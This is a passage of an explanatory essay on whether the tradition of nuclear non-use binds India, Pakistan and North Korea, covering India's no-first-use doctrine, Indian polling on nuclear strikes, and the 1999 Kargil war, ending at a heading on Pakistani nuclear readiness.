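# Whether the Tradition of Not Using Nuclear Weapons Binds India, Pakistan and North Korea

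## What the non-use tradition is and how to tell whether a state is bound by it

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The number of nuclear-armed states has since grown from one to nine. Several have fought long wars without using the weapon, and a few have lost such wars. Political scientists call this record, together with the expectation that it will continue, the tradition of non-use. Many also think that a norm called the nuclear taboo, the belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong or unacceptable, helps to sustain the tradition.

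The norm took shape in the first decades of the Cold War, in arguments among the United States, the Soviet Union, their allies and their critics. India, Pakistan and North Korea built their arsenals later. It is hard to tell whether the norm restrains them or whether they have held back only because they fear retaliation, since their record of non-use would look the same either way.

### How the tradition arose

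In 1945 few Americans thought of the atomic bomb as a forbidden weapon. About 86 percent of those surveyed shortly after the war approved of its use on Japan, according to *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005), a history of how that attitude changed. President Truman had private misgivings. He halted further atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki, and in 1946 he put the weapons in civilian rather than military custody. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined a new category, "weapons of mass destruction", which grouped atomic bombs with poison gas and germ weapons, separate from conventional weapons. In November 1950 Truman told reporters that the bomb was under active consideration for Korea. The statement was untrue, according to *Containing the Atom* (Pauly, 2010), but it so alarmed the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he flew to Washington to plead against using the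 bomb.

The next administration tried to reverse the trend. In October 1953, President Eisenhower's government decided to treat nuclear weapons as available like other munitions, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told colleagues that month that "we must manage to remove the taboo". Dulles argued publicly for several years that small nuclear weapons were ordinary weapons. But hydrogen bomb tests were scattering radioactive fallout around the world, and a protest movement spread through North America, Western Europe and Japan. By 1957 Dulles conceded that world opinion would not accept nuclear use in local wars.

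The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 then brought the superpowers so close to war that they began to sign agreements restraining themselves. In 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline and to ban atmospheric tests, and they later agreed to limit missile defences. In 1978 the United States and other nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

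Tannenwald concludes from this history that the taboo grew partly against the wishes of the strongest nuclear power. Protesters, non-nuclear governments and the UN promoted it, and Soviet propaganda helped. India, which did not yet have the bomb, spent years among the critics, so it already had some familiarity with the norm when it later had to decide whether to keep it.

### The nine nuclear-armed states

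*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. The United States and Russia hold about 83 percent of those stockpiles. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had tested a device before 1967, and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons.

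| State | First nuclear test | Standing under the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Recognised |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1949 | Recognised |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | Recognised |
| France | 1960 | Recognised |
| China | 1964 | Recognised |
| Israel | None acknowledged; arsenal thought to date from the late 1960s | **Outside:** never joined |
| India | 1974, then a weapons series in 1998 | **Outside:** never joined |
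| Pakistan | 1998 | **Outside:** never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | **Outside:** joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

The date of a state's first test only roughly indicates when it acquired the bomb. Pakistan could probably have built a weapon years before it tested one. The four nuclear states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty were the last to acquire the bomb.

### Why nobody has used the bomb: three explanations

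The simplest explanation for non-use is deterrence, which is restraint that comes from fear of the opponent's retaliation and involves no norm. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2025), a review of the research, criticizes scholars for tending to conflate the amount of damage retaliation would do with the likelihood that the opponent would carry it out. A leader may hold back because of a small chance of enormous damage or because lesser damage is nearly certain. Another explanation is military utility. Leaders may find that a nuclear weapon would not help them because it would endanger their own troops, ruin the territory they want, or do a job that conventional weapons can do.

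As an explanation for non-use, deterrence has an obvious gap because some opponents cannot retaliate. *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts* (T. V. Paul, 1995) counted ten significant wars between nuclear states and non-nuclear adversaries from Korea to the Gulf War of 1991, and the non-nuclear side started five of them. A defender of deterrence can answer that the nuclear state still had to fear the enemy's patron, or the precedent it would set for its own future enemies. That answer leads towards Paul's own theory.

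Paul (2009), in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, attributes non-use to the weapon's horrendous effects and to the harm that using it would do to the user's reputation. A government that used the bomb would look barbarous, signal bad intentions and set a precedent for others. Nuclear states know this, so they deter themselves even when no one else deters them. Each decision to refrain then becomes a reason for the next, until the practice becomes what Paul calls an "accustomed obligation". In this account, states refrain mainly because they calculate the consequences, and a sense of proper conduct reinforces their restraint. Paul had used the word "taboo" in 1995, though he admitted using it loosely, and the book argues against it. People do not weigh the pros and cons of breaking a taboo such as the one on incest, and societies punish those who break it, whereas nuclear governments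 openly state the circumstances in which they would use the bomb.

Tannenwald defines the taboo as a belief about non-use, distinct from non-use itself. It forbids any first use, however small the weapon, and its core is the old moral idea that killing noncombatants and causing excessive destruction are wrong. She gives weight to the fact that leaders began to speak of a taboo in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any record of non-use. Some object that states with war plans cannot hold a taboo. She replies that prohibitions of this kind work by narrowing the exceptions, and that nuclear use has become unthinkable for almost every purpose except the last resort. Her reply is reasonable as history, but it leaves a great deal to what a government counts as a last resort, and the later nuclear states differ widely on that.

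The theories also make different predictions about the effect of a violation, which only a nuclear attack could test. Scott Sagan, who like Paul prefers the term "tradition", holds that one violation could easily break it. Tannenwald thinks a taboo might survive if other states treated the act as an aberration, though she concedes that the nuclear taboo is more fragile than most.

### Keeping a norm for gain and keeping it from belief

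Neither scholar thinks that leaders refrain for one reason only. Tannenwald, in a 2021 essay on India and Pakistan for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, allows that leaders can observe the taboo because they fear the political consequences of breaking it or because they believe that breaking it would be wrong. The first is instrumental observance, in which a state keeps the norm to avoid losing reputation, support or money. The second is internalised observance.

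Some American leaders have held the taboo themselves, while others have been constrained by people who did. Eisenhower and Dulles resented the taboo and did not share it, but they complied because voters and allies believed in it. Dean Rusk, secretary of state in the 1960s, later wrote that a nuclear strike would have left the country wearing "the mark of Cain". In 1972 President Nixon talked to his adviser Henry Kissinger about using a nuclear weapon on North Vietnam, but on Tannenwald's reading of the tapes, both men knew that other people's beliefs constrained them.

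Instrumental observance therefore depends on an audience that believes in the norm and a leader who needs that audience. Eisenhower's audience was the public at home and allied governments. A later nuclear state's audience may be mostly abroad, in which case its restraint would weaken if foreign governments stopped caring about the norm or had nothing left to offer. Internalised observance should continue without an audience, though nobody knows whether it would survive the prospect of national defeat.

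### What would count as evidence

Fear of retaliation, concern for reputation and moral belief all lead to non-use, so another year without nuclear use is equally consistent with each of them.

In a 1995 article, Paul inferred a taboo from the fact that nuclear states had spared opponents who could not retaliate, although no treaty explicitly banned nuclear use. This inference rules out fear of retaliation and a treaty ban as explanations, but it works only if the weapon would have been useful. One of his cases is the Falklands War, which began when Argentina seized the islands from Britain in 1982. British ships reportedly carried nuclear depth charges to the war. Paul interviewed two Argentine sources eight years later and concluded that the junta had considered the possibility of a British nuclear response and dismissed it, partly because Britain would face the world's anger and partly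 because the superpowers would step in. That is decent evidence that the junta expected Britain not to use nuclear weapons. It is weak evidence that moral restraint held Britain back, since Britain had little use for a nuclear weapon on islands that it wanted back with their inhabitants alive.

Five kinds of evidence can do better, at least in principle.

| Evidence | If fear of retaliation or lack of military use explains restraint | If observance is instrumental | If observance is internalised |
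|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | First use stays open wherever it might help | A public pledge, with room to revise it | A pledge, with forces that match it |
| Weapon readiness | As high as the arsenal's survival requires | Restraint that outsiders can see | Restraint even where it is costly and unseen |
| What leaders say in private | Talk of retaliation, targets and fallout | Talk of allies, sanctions and world opinion | Leaders dismiss use as wrong, or never raise it |
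| Costs accepted to avoid use | Only costs below those of retaliation | Costs up to the value of the reputation | Heavy losses, perhaps defeat |
| Behaviour when retaliation is not feared | Use, where it would be effective | Restraint while others watch and care | Restraint regardless |

Doctrine is the easiest of these to find and the least reliable. The Soviet Union promised in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first, but Russia dropped the promise in 1993, probably because its conventional forces had weakened. The United States has never made such a promise, yet Rusk and the defence secretary Robert McNamara made it known that they would never advise a president to use nuclear weapons first. Both cases matter when interpreting India's no-first-use pledge.

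Readiness is harder to fake, because a state that stores its warheads away from its missiles cannot launch a nuclear strike as quickly. China has long stored its warheads this way, and Kristensen and Korda still place the great majority of them in storage, though they think up to 34 may now be with operational forces. But separate storage also guards against accidents, theft and disobedient officers, so it is stronger evidence of caution than of moral belief.

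Records of private discussions are the best evidence of leaders' motives. Tannenwald could show what Eisenhower and Dulles thought because the minutes of their meetings are open. Historians have nothing comparable for India, Pakistan or North Korea. Some researchers have turned to experiments instead. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino surveyed Americans and found only a weak aversion to nuclear use, with attitudes depending on how militarily useful the weapons would be. Goddard and Larkin report that when Carpenter and Montgomery reran the experiment with questions about law and ethics, they found that norms against targeting civilians did constrain opinion. According to a review for the scholarly forum ISSF, Pauly used records of Cold War wargames to test deterrence, practicality, precedent, reputation and ethics as explanations for non-use. He found that players worried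 about retaliation and about looking like warmongers. These studies cover only the American public and American officials, so they are weak evidence about how a Pakistani general, for example, would think.

The sacrifices a state makes to avoid using nuclear weapons are better evidence of whether the tradition binds it. The United States left Vietnam and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, and both lost standing as a result. Paul reads these defeats as signs of an entrenched taboo, but adds in a note that fear of upsetting the balance between the superpowers may have been a key factor. The Soviet Union also built up its conventional forces from the late 1960s so that it would not have to start a nuclear exchange in Europe. Prudence is enough to explain this expensive way of avoiding first use.

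The clearest test is a war in which the nuclear state has no retaliation to fear, such as China's against Vietnam in 1979. Deterrence then explains little or none of the state's restraint, which leaves the weapons' limited usefulness, concern for reputation, or a belief that using them is wrong. India and Pakistan provide almost no such cases, because each has had a nuclear-armed opponent in the other since 1998 at the latest, and North Korea's main adversary is the United States. Judgements about all three therefore have to rely on the weaker kinds of evidence and should be more tentative.

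### Why later nuclear states might be less bound, or more

Tannenwald reasons in her Stimson Center essay that if a long record of non-use strengthens the taboo, newer nuclear states should feel it less. She compares India and Pakistan, 23 years after their 1998 tests, with the superpowers in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. By then Washington and Moscow had the hotline and the test ban, and President Johnson had said during the 1964 campaign that 19 years without nuclear use was something to preserve. India and Pakistan had been through a comparable series of crises but had almost no arms control. The contrast is sharper than her dates imply, because the Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949 and the superpowers therefore had less time as nuclear rivals to reach these agreements.

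Being outside the NPT may also matter, because a government that has not taken on the treaty's obligations can more easily stay outside the norms that developed around it. Paul warned in 1995 that a state or armed force "not fully socialized into the tradition of nonuse" might use the weapon at the start of a war, in a stalemate or in the face of disaster. This was a conjecture, and no later nuclear state has used the weapon in these ways. Paul already counted India among the states that observed the taboo.

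Exclusion can also give a state a reason to keep the norm, because a nuclear-armed state that the treaty does not recognise has a motive to prove itself responsible. In 2010 India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, and President Obama jointly declared their support for strengthening the norm of non-use. The motive is instrumental, and its strength depends on what a government wants from others and can hope to get. India, which wanted civil nuclear trade and acceptance as a major power, had far more to gain from good conduct than North Korea has had under heavy sanctions.

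A later nuclear state that keeps the norm in order to be accepted takes its standard of responsible conduct partly from the older nuclear powers, which now ask less of themselves than they did when India and Pakistan tested. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026 without a replacement. According to Matthew Bunn's lecture *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2026), US agencies in 2022 put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons at 50 percent if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. In spring 2026, the NPT's members failed to agree on a final text for the third review conference in a row, though *Disarmament by Replacement* (Williams 2026) still lists the taboo among the intact pillars of the nuclear order.

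## India's no-first-use pledge and how firmly it is held

India has closer ties to the norm than any other later nuclear state. Its governments campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades before they built any, and since 1998 they have promised to use them only in reply to a nuclear attack. Tannenwald sees this no-first-use pledge as the taboo written into doctrine, and argues that if the taboo exists anywhere, it should exist in India. But India also gives up little by making the pledge, because its conventional forces are stronger than Pakistan's. The pledge alone is therefore weak evidence of whether Indians believe in the taboo. Better evidence comes from how governments have worded the pledge, how they store the weapons, and what Indians tell pollsters they would accept in a specific crisis.

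### A critic of the bomb before it had one

Jawaharlal Nehru, prime minister from independence in 1947 until 1964, called the bomb a "symbol of evil". In April 1954, after an American hydrogen bomb test had spread fallout across the Pacific, he asked the nuclear powers to stop testing. *The Trajectory of India's Nuclear Weapons Development Program* (2025) credits him with a monumental role in the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. The same article cites archival evidence that India was producing weapons-grade plutonium in May 1964, the month Nehru died and five months before China's first test. This kept open the option of building a weapon while India argued against the bomb abroad, but it does not show that India had decided to build one.

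India also campaigned against nuclear use at the United Nations. In 1978 the General Assembly adopted an Indian resolution declaring the use of nuclear weapons a crime against humanity, and from 1982 India regularly proposed a convention to prohibit it. India kept proposing the convention after its 1998 nuclear tests, even though the ban would have applied to its own weapons. But like the other nuclear powers, it stayed out of the 2017 negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether.

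India took its most absolute position before the International Court of Justice, which gave an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons in 1996. *India and the Policy of No First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Sundaram and Ramana, 2018) quotes the government's submission at length. India's lawyers argued that a reprisal must be proportionate, so a state could not lawfully answer a non-nuclear attack with a nuclear one. They also argued that even a nuclear reply to a nuclear attack would violate humanitarian law, because the prohibition was "an absolute one". By that argument, the retaliation on which India's doctrine now depends would be unlawful. Sundaram and Ramana see one arm of the government contradicting another, since India had proposed a joint no-first-use agreement to Pakistan in 1994. India also risked little by making the argument, as it had not yet declared itself a nuclear power and an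 absolute ban would have embarrassed the five states that had.

Some Indian leaders seem to have believed what they said about nuclear weapons. Indira Gandhi, who authorised the 1974 test, apparently had second thoughts about it, and Morarji Desai, prime minister in the late 1970s, declared that India would neither test again nor manufacture nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than any UN vote that India observed the tradition out of conviction. However, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, who ordered the 1998 tests and then made the no-first-use pledge, came from a different party and had long wanted an Indian bomb. Moral aversion may help explain why India took so long to arm itself, but it explains Vajpayee's pledge less well.

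### From proposal to doctrine

Two advocates of an Indian bomb did much to make no first use part of the plan for it. General K. Sundarji, later army chief, worked through a series of war scenarios in an unpublished 1984 paper and concluded that a nuclear-armed India would never have reason to strike first. In 1985 K. Subrahmanyam, a civil servant and newspaper columnist, proposed that India and Pakistan sign a protocol against first use, modelled on the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas and germ warfare, and then invite China and the Soviet Union to join. That year an official committee that examined the cost of a nuclear deterrent is believed to have recommended a small force under a strict no-first-use doctrine.

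Shivshankar Menon, who later served as national security adviser, remembers Sundarji differently. In Menon's account, which Sundaram and Ramana reproduce, the general was attracted in the mid-1980s to the idea of using the bomb against China's larger conventional forces, but the idea lost its appeal as India's own forces improved. If Menon is right, no first use prevailed partly because India had less need to use nuclear weapons first, as a theory based on military interest would predict.

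On 27 May 1998, two weeks after the tests, Vajpayee presented a paper to parliament in which he blamed the first-use doctrines of some established nuclear powers for leaving India "with little choice". China, the rival that Indian advocates of the bomb cited most, had promised no first use since 1964. The paper renewed India's offer to negotiate a no-first-use agreement with Pakistan or any other country. Tannenwald dates India's unilateral pledge to Vajpayee's speech that day. In December, Vajpayee told parliament that India had formally announced the policy, along with a promise not to use nuclear weapons against states without them.

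An advisory board of experts then wrote a draft doctrine, which the government released in August 1999. The board began by calling the use of nuclear weapons one of the gravest threats to humanity, according to the text in the Arms Control Association's *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine*. It promised that India would not strike first but would answer a nuclear attack with "punitive retaliation". It also called for a triad of nuclear weapons on aircraft, land-based missiles and vessels at sea, which many observers took to imply an arsenal of several hundred weapons. Vajpayee's caretaker government did not formally approve the draft.

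The Prime Minister's Office (2003) published a one-page summary of India's official doctrine on 4 January 2003. The doctrine kept no first use and provided for nuclear retaliation if Indian territory, or Indian forces anywhere, came under nuclear attack, so a Pakistani nuclear strike on Indian tanks inside Pakistan would count. Retaliation would now be "massive" instead of punitive. The government also reserved the right to answer a major biological or chemical attack with nuclear weapons, an exception that Tannenwald traces to American policy. Eleven weeks earlier, India's disarmament ambassador, Rakesh Sood, had told a UN committee that he was deeply concerned about states that reserved the right to use nuclear weapons against other kinds of weapons of mass destruction.

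The exception matters because a government that answered nerve gas with a nuclear weapon would be the first to use one, which would break the taboo. There is no record of India coming close to this, and the exception may be only an extra deterrent. But the government added it without any visible struggle over principle.

The threat of massive retaliation raised a separate problem of credibility. *Is India Nuclear Doctrine Credible* (2017), an article in the Indian periodical *Journal of Defence Studies*, asks whether India would really destroy Lahore over the loss of several dozen tanks, knowing that Pakistan could then destroy Indian cities. Menon, a former national security adviser, had already answered this objection in his memoir, *Choices* (2016), where he wrote that nothing in the doctrine prevents a proportionate reply, since it "speaks of punitive retaliation". But "punitive" comes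 from the 1999 draft, and the government replaced it with "massive" in the 2003 text. Menon was thus reading the doctrine more loosely than it was written, and others could read the no-first-use clause just as loosely.

In January 2003 the same advisory board recommended that India consider withdrawing the pledge, because the other nuclear states had not accepted the policy. George Fernandes, the defence minister, refused. Dawn's *New Delhi to stay with N-doctrine* reported that he thought India could safely keep the pledge because it had an adequate capability to strike back, and he made no moral argument for it.

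### What would make the pledge more than words

A no-first-use pledge is more believable if the weapons are hard to use first. For most of the period since 1998, India is thought to have stored its warheads partly disassembled and apart from its missiles. To strike first, it would have had to assemble the warheads and fit them to the missiles, which an enemy might notice. Civilians also control the arsenal. According to the Arms Control Association, only the Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, can order a nuclear strike, so a general who was losing a battle could not order one himself.

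These arrangements fit the pledge well, but caution alone could explain them, as it could explain China's. India's attitude to battlefield nuclear weapons is somewhat better evidence, since an army that thought them useful in combat would be expected to ask for some. Sood (2026) writes in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* that India makes no distinction between tactical and strategic nuclear weapons and regards none of them as a means of fighting a war. General V. P. Malik, then the army chief, called nuclear weapons "political weapons" in a 1998 interview and again in a letter to his commanders during the 1999 war.

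But Sood also explains why India can take this view. It can meet most foreseeable threats with conventional forces, so it has a clear interest in keeping any war with Pakistan non-nuclear. China is a harder case because India is the weaker side and might gain something from using nuclear weapons first. The two countries have been in a military standoff in the Himalayas since 2020, yet neither has made nuclear threats. Sood cannot tell whether this is because both have pledged no first use or because China, preoccupied with the United States, would lose stature by threatening a lesser power. China's pledge also makes India's easier to keep.

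Reputation is the best-documented motive for the pledge, although Narendra Modi, prime minister since 2014, said in 2019 that the policy came from India's "own ethos" and not from world pressure. According to Tannenwald, Indian policymakers agreed years before the tests that a nuclear-armed India would need a no-first-use doctrine to show that its weapons were defensive, and they knew that other governments would accept its new status only if it looked responsible. India later used its record of restraint to obtain the 2008 agreement that opened civil nuclear trade with the United States. Its diplomats have also cited the pledge to argue that India need not sign treaties that would limit its arsenal, and to make Pakistan look irresponsible.

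### Statements and submarines

Indian politicians have raised doubts about the pledge several times without changing it. Modi's party promised in its 2014 election manifesto to revise the nuclear doctrine, though Modi himself then said that no first use would stay. In 2016 the defence minister, Manohar Parrikar, asked why India should bind itself, and his ministry said this was his personal opinion. The most serious remark came in August 2019, when a later defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said at the site of India's nuclear tests that India had strictly adhered to no first use, but that what happens in future depends on the circumstances.

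Singh's remark did not change the policy, and any government can revise its doctrine. But a pledge reassures an opponent only if the opponent expects it to hold in a crisis, and Singh left open whether it would. Sundaram and Ramana had already concluded in 2018 that the pledge was neither stable nor a reliable guide to what Indian leaders would do. The formal doctrine has been steadier, as the 2003 text has survived 23 years, several governments, doubts from two defence ministers and contrary advice from the board that drafted its predecessor. The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026) still listed no first use as India's stated doctrine in June 2026.

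Changes in the weapons may matter more than what ministers say. Kristensen and Korda estimate that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026, up from 180 a year earlier, compared with about 170 in Pakistan and 620 in China. They also think India may be starting to keep some warheads mated to their launchers in peacetime. Their table lists 12 deployed Indian warheads, as The Wire's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime* (2026) pointed out. SIPRI had never before listed any for India.

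The figure of 12 is less certain than the headlines suggest. In the text of their chapter, Kristensen and Korda write only that India "may have started" to put a small number of warheads on a single submarine that makes occasional patrols. They infer this from the patrols and from India's practice of placing missiles in sealed canisters. India publishes nothing about the size of its arsenal. The figure would match the capacity of one Arihant-class submarine, which can carry 12 K-15 missiles with a range of 750 kilometres.

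A submarine cannot return to port to collect its warheads after a nuclear attack, so a patrol intended to deter has to carry them. This gives a naval crew complete weapons and removes the physical barrier of separate storage, which was one reason to believe the pledge. But submarines also make the pledge more believable, because they are the part of an arsenal that an enemy is least likely to destroy, and a government that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to strike early. Vajpayee made this point in December 1998, when he told parliament that no first use required forces able to survive an attack. Storing missiles ready to launch in canisters is more worrying, because although they are less exposed than missiles that crews must assemble, their speed of launch would be just as useful to a government that wanted to fire first.

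### Is India preparing to strike Pakistan's arsenal?

Since 2017 scholars have disputed whether India is moving towards counterforce, meaning attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. The political scientist Vipin Narang argued that year that it was, in remarks for South Asian Voices, a website on the region's security. He suggested that India's strategy might be "decoupling" into one of assured retaliation against China and a more aggressive one against Pakistan, possibly including a strike to disarm it.

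The argument for striking first starts from the weakness of massive retaliation. If Pakistan used a small nuclear weapon against Indian troops, India could destroy Pakistani cities and have its own destroyed in return, or it could make a limited reply and leave Pakistan with most of its arsenal. Destroying the arsenal would avoid both outcomes, and it would work best before Pakistan had fired anything. Menon wrote in *Choices* of a "potential gray area" in which India might find it useful to strike first, for example if it were certain that a nuclear-armed opponent was about to launch. Some Indians might consider that pre-emption and compatible with the pledge. It would still break the taboo as Tannenwald defines it, and it would depend on intelligence that could be wrong.

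Narang and Christopher Clary set out the full case in *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019). They pointed to statements by serving and retired officials who favoured counterforce targeting or described exceptions to no first use. They also cited India's acquisition of accurate missiles, surveillance systems and missile defences, all of which a disarming strike would need, but judged that such a strike would be exceptionally difficult. Rajesh Rajagopalan, an Indian scholar of nuclear strategy, replied in *India and Counterforce: A Question of Evidence* (2020), disputing that the statements and weapons amounted to a new strategy.

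The statements are the weaker part of the case. The Wire's *Decoding India's Nuclear Status* objects that much of the speculation about a changed strategy extrapolates from a few remarks by current and former officials. Menon had been out of office for two years when his book appeared, and a memoir does not commit a government. But he had been at the centre of nuclear policy and chose to publish the passage.

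The hardware could serve more than one purpose. Narang accepts this, and argues that the weapons India needs for retaliation against China would also give it options against Pakistan. In March 2024, for example, India tested the Agni-V missile with several separately aimed warheads. Such warheads can overwhelm missile defences, which a state worried about China would want, or hit many military targets at once, which a disarming strike would require. Surveillance systems also have obvious uses in conventional war.

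Those who doubt that India is planning a first strike have the stronger case, at least for now. Tannenwald considers the small size of India's arsenal the most important evidence against such a plan. With about 190 warheads, India would have to attack a Pakistani force of about 170 and keep enough in reserve to deter China. Even if it destroyed nine-tenths of Pakistan's warheads, 17 would remain, more than enough to ruin India's largest cities. India's arsenal grew by about ten warheads in a year, which does not look like a crash programme for a first strike. Clary and Narang are more persuasive about where India is heading, because its missiles are becoming faster to launch and more numerous while its officials say less clearly what they would do. Whatever the present government intends, these changes make it easier for a future one to break the pledge.

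### What Indians tell pollsters

If the Indian public believed firmly in the norm, a prime minister might keep the pledge to avoid punishment at home, much as Eisenhower deferred to Americans who held a taboo he did not share. Valentino and Sagan ran the first detailed test of this belief, polling 1,000 Indians online in December 2015, and reported the results in *Atomic attraction* (Indian Express, 2016). The results suggested that the belief was not firm, although 90 percent agreed, when asked in general terms, that India should not use nuclear weapons unless another country had already used them against it.

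The pollsters then described a specific crisis in which Indian intelligence reports that Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistan-based terrorist group, has stolen nuclear material and is suspected of building a bomb in a bunker outside Lahore. The prime minister can attack the bunker with one nuclear missile or several conventional ones. Separate groups of respondents read versions with different odds of success and numbers of civilian deaths.

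| Chance of destroying the bunker | Expected Pakistani civilian deaths | Preferred the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| 90% with either weapon | 1,000 with either weapon | 53% |
| 90% nuclear, 45% conventional | 1,000 with either weapon | 72% |
| 90% nuclear, 45% conventional | 50,000 nuclear, 1,000 conventional | 51% |

The most telling result is that 53 percent preferred the nuclear strike even when it offered no military advantage, since even a mild taboo should have tipped people towards the conventional missiles. Of those who chose the nuclear strike, 42 percent said they wanted to send a strong message to India's enemies. In a similar American poll about al-Qaeda in Syria, about 19 percent preferred the nuclear strike when the two weapons were equally effective. The Indian result is limited by the scenario, in which the target was a terrorist group about to acquire a bomb of its own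 and Pakistani retaliation was not mentioned. It is also limited by the sample, because internet users in India were richer and better educated than average. Valentino and Sagan guess that a representative sample would have been more willing to use the bomb, since education usually goes with moderation about force.

Later surveys with broader samples have pointed in different directions. In *Atomic Aversions in Enduring Rivalries*, Verma and Thakkar (2024) reported a nationally representative survey of 12,544 Indians. They asked respondents whether they would support using a nuclear bomb on Pakistan after a terrorist attack, and tested the effect of a 50 percent chance that the respondent's own city would be hit in return. They found an aversion to nuclear use, but not all of it was a taboo. Some respondents objected on moral grounds, and they tended to be younger, female, educated and Muslim.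 Others doubted the bomb's military value or considered how Pakistan would respond.

*Testing the Firebreak* (2026), a survey by a US-led team and Indian pollsters, came closer to the earlier result. In March 2023 the pollsters telephoned 4,155 Indian adults and described a fight over Kashmir in which Pakistan strikes a military base in Gujarat with either a conventional bomb or a small nuclear one. Some respondents had to choose between a conventional strike and a small nuclear strike that would kill the same number of people, and 59 percent chose the nuclear one. Others could also choose a large nuclear weapon. About 40 percent of them chose the small weapon and around 30 percent the large one, and it made little difference whether Pakistan had used a nuclear weapon first. A detailed description of fire and radiation shifted only about 5 percent towards the conventional strike, and only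 when Pakistan's attack had been conventional.

The wording probably explains much of the disagreement. Verma and Thakkar let people say no, whereas the other two surveys made them choose between strikes, even though many might have preferred not to attack at all. Forced choices exaggerate public support for nuclear war, but they are a good test of whether people see nuclear weapons as different in kind from other weapons, and most of these respondents did not. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, which draws on a 2023 poll of 27,250 people in 24 countries, reports that people around the world also support the taboo in principle but approve of nuclear strikes in certain scenarios.

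Most Indians also want a larger arsenal. In the Stimson Center's *Confidence and Nationalism in Modi's India* (2022), a telephone survey of 7,052 people, 68 percent said that India needed more nuclear weapons than its enemies have, and 13 percent wanted about as many. India would have to more than triple its stockpile to exceed China's present one. No one can predict from polls what a prime minister would do in a crisis, but an Indian leader would find little reason in them to expect voters to punish a first strike on Pakistan. Those who could penalize India for breaking the pledge are mostly foreign governments whose trade and recognition it sought when it made the promise.

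## The 1999 Kargil war

A year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, they fought for about two months in the mountains around Kargil, a town in Indian-held Kashmir. Ramana and Mian (2003), in *The nuclear confrontation in South Asia*, describe it as the first large-scale military engagement between two states with nuclear weapons. Scholars often use the war to illustrate the stability–instability paradox, the claim that smaller wars become safer to start when all-out nuclear war is unlikely. The war is also the earliest wartime evidence of what kept the two countries from using their nuclear weapons. Some scholars credit the nuclear taboo and others deterrence, though it is not obvious that using a nuclear weapon would have helped either government at any point in the war.

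### From infiltration to withdrawal

The Line of Control divides Indian-held from Pakistani-held Kashmir. Near Kargil it crosses such harsh country that both armies used to leave their highest posts empty in winter. In early 1999 Pakistani troops crossed the line and occupied heights of 14,000 to 16,000 feet that the Indian army had vacated. From there they could threaten the road from Srinagar to Leh, which India needs to supply its forces facing China in Ladakh. According to Sood, Pakistan had begun its preparations before the winter set in. They were therefore well advanced in February 1999, when Vajpayee and Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, met in Lahore and promised to reduce the risk of accidental or unauthorised nuclear use.

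Pakistan claimed that the intruders were Kashmiri militants. General Pervez Musharraf, its army chief during the war and later its president, writes in his memoir, *In the Line of Fire* (2006), that soldiers filled gaps on Pakistan's own side of the line with more than 100 small posts, while "freedom fighters" occupied over 500 square miles of Indian-held territory. His figures for the five sectors add up to only 413. But on 26 May, Indian intelligence intercepted a telephone call between Musharraf, who was visiting Beijing, and his chief of general staff in Islamabad. The call showed that the army had planned and carried out the operation. India sent transcripts to Sharif and to foreign governments.

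India had discovered the intruders earlier in May and counterattacked with infantry and artillery. On 24 May it decided to send in its air force, which had not attacked Pakistani forces since the 1971 war. But Vajpayee forbade his forces to cross the Line of Control or the international border, even in pursuit. Indian soldiers had to fight uphill against well-placed defenders, while politicians and commentators at home called for attacks on Pakistan's supply routes and for new fronts elsewhere. Ramana and Mian report estimates of 1,200 to 2,000 casualties for the two sides combined, without separating the dead from the wounded. During the war, Pakistan's government denied that its army was fighting, but in 2010 the army briefly listed about 450 Kargil dead on its website.

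In private, India threatened to lift Vajpayee's restriction. In June his national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, told his American counterpart, Samuel Berger, that India could not stay restrained for long and would escalate unless Pakistan withdrew. Bruce Riedel, then President Clinton's adviser on South Asia, describes the meeting in *Remembering Sandy Berger and the day he saved the world* (2015). At a 2013 Brookings event, Riedel also said that India had considered blockading a Pakistani port, which he thought would have escalated the war at once. American officials meanwhile urged India to show restraint. The deputy chief of India's Washington embassy recalls in Open Magazine's *Kargil and Clinton* that they warned him everywhere he went not to cross the line, and that they thought even India's bombing on its own side was excessive.

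By early July Pakistan had little foreign support. China advised a return to the earlier positions, the G8 and the European Union called on Pakistan to respect the Line of Control, and the US Congress began to consider a resolution to suspend international loans to it. Sharif flew to Washington on 3 July to ask for help. Clinton met him the next day at Blair House, the presidential guest house, and told him he had a press statement ready blaming Pakistan for the whole crisis. Sharif gave way, and in their *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan* (1999) the two leaders agreed on "concrete steps" to restore the line. Clinton promised to take a personal interest in renewed talks between India and Pakistan once it was restored. The fighting ended on 26 July. In October the army overthrew Sharif, and Musharraf took power.

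### Was Pakistan readying nuclear weapons?

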